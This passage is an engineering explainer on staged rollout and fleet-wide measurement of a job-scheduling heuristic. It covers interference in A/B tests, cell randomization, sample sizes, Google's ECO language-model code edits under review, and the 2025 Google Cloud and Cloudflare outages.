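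## Rolling out in stages and measuring the whole fleet

Unlike a change to a chip, a new scheduling heuristic can be deployed to a few machines first. A staged release should reveal harm while few jobs depend on the heuristic, and it should show whether the promised gain is real. A handful of cells is often enough to detect serious harm, but measuring a gain of less than one percent can require hundreds of cells.

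### The stages in order

| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run: the scheduler logs the new rule's choices but acts on the old rule's | Crashes, undefined scores, slow decisions, how often the two rules disagree | Any crash, or a rate of disagreement far from the offline result |
| Canary: one or a few cells use the new rule | Serious harm to live jobs | A guardrail metric passes its limit |
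| Random sample of cells | The size of the gain | The gain is too small to justify the change |
| Wider release, with some cells held back on the old rule | Slow effects, such as users changing their requests | The advantage over the held-back cells disappears |
| Full release | Effects that need the whole fleet, such as a shared service running short of capacity | A fleet-wide alarm, or a shrinking emergency reserve |
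| Periodic re-measurement | Whether the new rule still beats the old one | No remaining gain |

A shadow run uses some extra computing but puts no jobs at risk. It can't show how the new rule would affect a cell, because the old rule still determines which machines fill up. For example, it would not reveal the earlier problem of small jobs spreading across every empty machine, because the formula would only score machines that the old rule had filled. The log does give a rough check on the predicted gain. If both rules choose the same machine for 99.9 percent of jobs, a predicted saving of several percent is hard to believe.

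The canary should include ordinary cells, not only the least important ones, and run through at least one busy period. Even then, a clean result can miss a high failure rate. Suppose ten cells run the new rule for four weeks without a serious failure. If failures are independent, a true rate of 7 percent per cell per week would still produce this result about one time in 20. In a fleet of 200 cells, that rate would mean around 14 failures a week.

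In the next two stages, the team should choose the cells at random. If it holds back the cells whose owners objected to the change, the converted and unconverted cells will differ in other ways too. A team that intends to convert every cell can randomize the order, which provides a comparison group at each step until the last.

Keeping some cells on the old rule lets the operator see whether the new rule's gain survives seasonal peaks and later changes to the scheduler, but it sacrifices some capacity. In a fleet of one million machines, a rule that gains 0.7 percent frees the equivalent of 7,000 machines. Keeping a tenth of the fleet on the old rule gives up about 700 of those for as long as the comparison lasts.

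### Why splitting jobs within a cell misleads

Jobs in the same cell compete for the same machines, which complicates an A/B test that assigns half of a cell's jobs to each rule at random. Companies routinely test websites this way, and testing both rules in one cell would take far fewer resources.

Suppose the new rule's jobs take the machines that suit them best, and the old rule's jobs get what remains. Compared with the cell before the test, the new rule's jobs gain 2 points on some measure of efficiency and the others lose 1.5. The A/B test shows an advantage of 3.5 points, although the cell as a whole has gained only 0.25:

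(2 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.25

The 0.25 doesn't predict the result of a full release either. When every job uses the new rule, no old-rule jobs are left to take good machines from, so the gain could vanish. It could also grow if the rule works better when all placements on a machine follow it.

Statisticians call this problem interference. Three quantities help to separate its parts, where p is the share of jobs on the new rule:

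A/B difference = new rule's result at p − old rule's result at p

spillover = old rule's result at p − old rule's result when nobody uses the new one

total effect = new rule's result when everybody uses it − old rule's result when nobody does

In the example, the A/B difference is 3.5 points and the spillover is −1.5. The operator wants to know the total effect, which the test did not measure. Without interference, the spillover would be zero and the A/B difference would equal the total effect.

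Stranded capacity is also hard to attribute to either rule, because it depends on all the jobs on a machine. If both rules placed jobs on a machine, nobody can tell which one stranded its last 18 cores. Splitting the machines into two groups helps only if each group has its own stream of jobs. Otherwise, one scheduler chooses among all the machines, and the groups compete for the same jobs.

### Measured interference at Netflix

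Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) measured this error on live traffic in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its videos to reduce the load on the internet. Its traffic fell by 25 percent in many countries, and congestion eased for several internet providers. Yet when they capped the rate for only a random share of viewers on a congested network, the cap seemed to make things slightly worse.

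To find out why, they used two nearly identical links between Netflix and one provider that both filled up every evening. They capped 95 percent of sessions on one link and 5 percent on the other. This gave them an ordinary A/B test on each link and a comparison between a mostly capped link and a mostly uncapped one. The experiment covered about 14 million video sessions over five days.

| Measure | Capped compared with uncapped sessions on the same link | Mostly capped link compared with mostly uncapped link |
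|---|---|---|
| Throughput (data received per second) | 5% lower on both links | 12% higher |
| Shortest round-trip time | 5% longer on one link, 12% longer on the other | 24% shorter |
| Wait before a video starts | No significant improvement | 10% shorter |
| Video data rate | Close to the figure on the right | 33% lower |

Capped sessions left bandwidth free on the link, and uncapped sessions on the same link used it. Uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link had 16 percent higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the other link. Because both capped and uncapped sessions benefited, comparing them did not show the improvement. The A/B tests were much more accurate for the video data rate, because the cap lowers it directly, regardless of what other viewers do.

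The A/B tests, one with 5 percent of traffic capped and the other with 95 percent, both showed a 5 percent drop in throughput. A team might have taken the matching results as confirmation. The useful clue was the spillover, so engineers who split traffic should also check whether the group on the old rule has changed.

The comparison between links is imperfect because Spang and colleagues compared 95 percent deployment with 5 percent, rather than full deployment with none, and because one link already had 20 percent more sessions with interrupted playback before the experiment. But the links had similar throughput and round-trip times beforehand, so this imbalance can't easily explain results that changed direction.

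In a small laboratory network, Spang and colleagues showed that interference can also make a test show a gain that disappears when everyone gets the change. Ten programs shared one link, each using either one connection or two. In every split, programs with two connections received twice as much data per second as those with one. When all ten used two, none received more than when all ten used one, and the share of data that had to be sent again tripled.

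The percentages don't carry over from a network link to a cell of machines. But two packing rules in one cell also compete for limited capacity, and that kind of competition caused the error at Netflix.

### Randomizing cells or switching them over time

The simplest remedy is to give each cell a single rule. The team groups cells into pairs of similar size, hardware and workload, then randomly picks one cell in each pair to receive the new rule. Both groups run at the same time, so a holiday or another software release affects them equally. Some interference may remain if users can move work between cells. If they do so often, the team should randomize whole sites instead.

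The alternative is a switchback, in which one cell alternates between the rules in random order. Each cell then serves as its own comparison, which helps an operator with few cells. Spang and colleagues suggest starting with one-day intervals for network algorithms. They also suggest leaving a few percent of traffic on the other algorithm during each interval to measure the spillover.

They checked this design by taking some days of data from one Netflix link and some from the other, as if a single link had switched. The confidence intervals included every estimate from the full experiment. A simulated before-and-after comparison, with a single switch between Thursday and Friday, gave biased results for throughput and two other measures, probably because people watch more or at different times on weekends. In a week when neither link was capped, before-and-after comparisons showed false effects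 on most measures, while the switchbacks showed none. Both designs reused data from the same two links, so this checks the method but does not independently replicate the results.

For job placement, the main problem with switchbacks is carryover. After a switch, jobs placed under the previous rule keep running and still determine which gaps are free. Suppose jobs last a week on average and are equally likely to finish at any moment, however long they have already run. One day after a switch, about 13 percent of the running jobs were placed under the current rule, and that share takes three weeks to reach 95 percent. If the team ignores the first three weeks of each interval and measures the next two, ten intervals take almost a year. Some jobs on Borg run indefinitely, which makes the wait longer.

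Switchbacks therefore suit rules whose effects fade quickly, such as one that spreads web requests across servers. For a packing rule, randomizing whole cells is usually better if the operator has enough of them.

### How many cells a 0.7 percent gain needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a gain of 0.7 percentage points in usable capacity, and results vary between cells with a standard deviation of 3 points. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain (the test's power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two equal groups, the standard formula gives:

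cells per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 / 0.7)² ≈ 288

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With 10,000 machines in each cell, the two groups would contain nearly 5.8 million machines, far more than most companies own. A trial with 20 cells per group could reliably detect only gains of about 2.7 points or more.

As with recorded workloads, jobs from the same cell are not independent results. Treating them as independent makes the confidence interval far too narrow, so a chance difference between a few cells will look like a proven gain.

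Even with 288 cells per group, the estimate of the gain would be imprecise. If the observed gain were 0.7 points, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.2 points. That would be enough to conclude that the rule helps, but the range would be too wide for planning next year's purchases.

Pairing each cell's result with its own past can reduce the number of cells a great deal. The team measures every cell for a month before the trial and a month during it, takes the change in each, and compares the average change in the two groups. Lasting differences between cells then cancel out. The standard deviation of the change depends on r, the correlation between a cell's results in the two months:

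standard deviation of the change = 3 × √(2 × (1 − r))

| Correlation between months | Standard deviation of the change | Cells needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points | 577 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 288 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 115 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 points | 58 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 points | 29 |

Subtracting the earlier month adds more noise than it removes when the correlation is below 0.5. A regression that uses the earlier month as an input avoids this, and at a correlation of 0.5 it needs about 216 cells per group instead of 288. The team can calculate the correlation from old records before the trial begins.

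Operators still need a comparison group when they use pairing. If cells with the new rule improve by 1.5 points while cells without it improve by 0.8, the rule accounts for 0.7 points and something else accounts for the rest. An operator who measured only the first group would credit the rule with more than twice its real effect. This is why it matters that Google has not published the comparison group for its own 0.7 percent figure.

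The team should also fix the length of the trial in advance. If it checks the results five times and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent.

### Measuring small effects across a fleet

A cell-level trial also needs a sensible measure of performance. One data center may run thousands of different jobs on shared hardware, according to The Morning Paper's *WSMeter* (2018), a summary of a Google paper on evaluating whole data centers. The measure therefore has to cover all of these jobs to show whether a change is worth deploying. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) add in *WSMeter* that existing load-testing benchmarks assume a program has a machine to itself.

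A simple average can mislead when the mix of jobs changes. In an invented example, batch jobs use 60 percent of a cell's processor time and complete 1 unit of work per second, while search uses 40 percent and completes 2 units. The average is 1.4. A new rule makes both 1 percent faster, but in the same month batch work grows to 65 percent of processor time. The average falls to about 1.36, an apparent loss of 2.6 percent. Keeping the original weights of 60 and 40 gives the correct gain of 1 percent.

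Meta has a system that looks for performance losses much smaller than this. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it catches losses as small as 0.005 percent in production. The system watches around 800,000 series of measurements, including throughput, latency, and processor and memory use. At that scale, false alarms are a serious problem. If the system checked each series once a day with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, engineers would receive 800 false alarms a day.

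sysdesign-wiki's *FBDetect* summarizes an engineering post that Meta published in April 2026. According to this second-hand account, FBDetect now finds thousands of performance losses a week across Meta's fleet and traces them to the code changes responsible. People traditionally fixed them, and since 2026 Meta has also used an AI system for this.

Tiny effects are easier to find when they are concentrated in one place. If a function uses 0.1 percent of a fleet's processor time and becomes 5 percent slower, the fleet's total processor time rises by 0.005 percent, but the function's own rises by 5 percent. Engineers can therefore measure an edit to a particular function by looking at that function alone, but they can't do this for a packing rule, because its benefit is spread over every machine in the cell.

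### ECO's record at Google

Google uses function-level measurement in ECO, a system that finds inefficient C++ code and asks a language model to improve it. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe how an edit reaches production:

1. ECO searches costly functions for code that resembles inefficiencies engineers have fixed before.
2. A language model writes the edit, and ECO runs every test in Google's codebase that the edit affects.
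3. The model reviews its own edit against a checklist of common errors.
4. The engineers who own the code decide whether to accept it.
5. After release, a profiler that samples programs across the fleet tracks how many running programs contain the edit, and ECO compares this with changes in their performance.

The last step is necessary because Google's services update at different times. While an edit is spreading, services that have it can be compared with services that don't. This comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because the services that update first may differ from the rest.

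ECO has contributed more than 6,400 accepted changes and over 25,000 lines of code. Lin and colleagues put the savings at several hundred thousand normalized processor cores, a unit that adjusts for differences between types of hardware. Google rolled back less than 0.5 percent of the changes. The paper also gives separate results for three kinds of edit. A map here is a table that stores values under keys, and a vector is a list that can grow.

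| Kind of edit | Released | Rejected by automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers | Rolled back, as a share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unnecessary copies | 46.7% | 16.1% | 35.8% | 0.3% |
| Avoid repeated map lookups | 15.5% | 37.4% | 46.6% | 0.8% |
| Reserve space for vectors in advance | 57.0% | 20.1% | 22.9% | 0.3% |

The rollback rate is low largely because of the filtering before release. Most of the map edits never reached production, and those that did were still more than twice as likely to need a rollback as edits of the other two kinds. Another company that used the same model with weaker tests and reviews should expect a higher rate. Edits are also rolled back only when someone notices harm, so an edit that saves nothing would usually stay in place.

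In one case, a reviewer replaced a correct ECO edit with a different version. Processor use rose sharply, and Google had to undo the change. Any revision made during review, even by an expert, needs the same tests as the original.

ECO shows that a company can measure and maintain thousands of model-written changes in production. It is weaker evidence about heuristics like the scheduling formula, because most ECO edits are meant to do the same work with less computation and so interfere little with other programs, whereas a packing rule changes where jobs run and may have side effects in programs that nobody edited.

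### Changes that spread everywhere at once

A careful staged release of code can still fail if the data the code uses reaches every machine at once. Two large outages in 2025 happened this way, though neither was caused by an evolved heuristic.

The first began at Google Cloud on June 12. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report:

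1. On May 29, Google added new checks to Service Control, a program that decides whether to allow requests to its cloud services. It released the code one region at a time.
2. The new code had a flaw that appeared only with a certain kind of policy data. No such data existed during the release, so the flawed part never ran.
3. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds.
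4. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had an emergency off switch, which was ready after about 25 minutes and in effect everywhere after 40. In the largest regions, though, so many copies of Service Control restarted at the same time that they overloaded the database they depended on. Google (2025) reported that the whole incident lasted three hours.

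Google's report says a feature flag would have caught the problem in testing. A feature flag is a setting that lets engineers install code everywhere but turn it on gradually. Sending the policy to one region first and waiting half an hour before continuing would probably also have confined the damage, given how quickly the engineers found the cause.

The second outage, on November 18, disrupted Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change, which the company was applying gradually, caused a query to return duplicate rows. Every five minutes, that query produced a file for a model that detects automated visitors, and Cloudflare sent the file to all its machines. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 that the traffic-routing software could accept,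 and that software failed.

The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose. Whether a file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had run the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team first suspected an attack. Engineers eventually replaced the file with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the failures began.

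Cloudflare's older software, which some customers were still using, kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away ordinary people. A packing formula could fail in a similar way. If a bad input made it give every machine the same score, the scheduler would keep placing jobs, but badly, and an alarm that detects crashes would not go off.

Google distributed its data quickly so that customers' usage limits would apply worldwide, and Cloudflare did so to keep up with attackers who change their methods. A packing heuristic's data rarely needs to spread that fast. Its constants, machine lists and thresholds can go through the same stages as its code, and the scheduler can check each new file and keep using the last good one if the check fails. The shadow run should also include deliberately faulty data, since a two-week release may not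 encounter any otherwise.

### Ownership after release

Once every cell uses the new rule, one team should remain responsible for it. The original project often ends at this point, while the jobs, machines and other parts of the scheduler keep changing.

The owners need alarms for drift as well as for sudden failures. Some alarms should track whether the workload is still within the range the rule was tested on, for example by measuring the share of jobs that need a whole machine. The old rule can also run in shadow mode on a sample of decisions. If the two rules disagreed on 8 percent of placements at release and now disagree on 20 percent, either the workload or the scheduler has changed. The new rule may still be working well, but the original measurement is no longer good evidence of its gain.

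A rollback plan also needs regular tests, because the old rule's code can stop working with newer versions of the scheduler if nobody runs it. Every few months, the team can return one cell to the old rule during a busy period and time the switch. Restoring the old code may take minutes, but restoring the old pattern of placements takes longer. With average job lifetimes of a week, as in the earlier example, half of the jobs placed by the new rule would still be running after almost five days. If a problem can't wait that long, the team needs to move or stop those jobs without causing a new overload, for instance by limiting how many restart at once.

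The team should set a date for comparing the rules again, perhaps a year after release, and bring it forward if the operator introduces new hardware or a major new workload. This is easy if some cells were held back from the original release. If none were, the team can return a random sample of cells to the old rule and wait for most of the existing jobs to finish before measuring. The team should decide in advance how small a gain would still justify keeping the new rule. The comparison will need about as many cells as the original trial, and more if the gain has shrunk, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cells.
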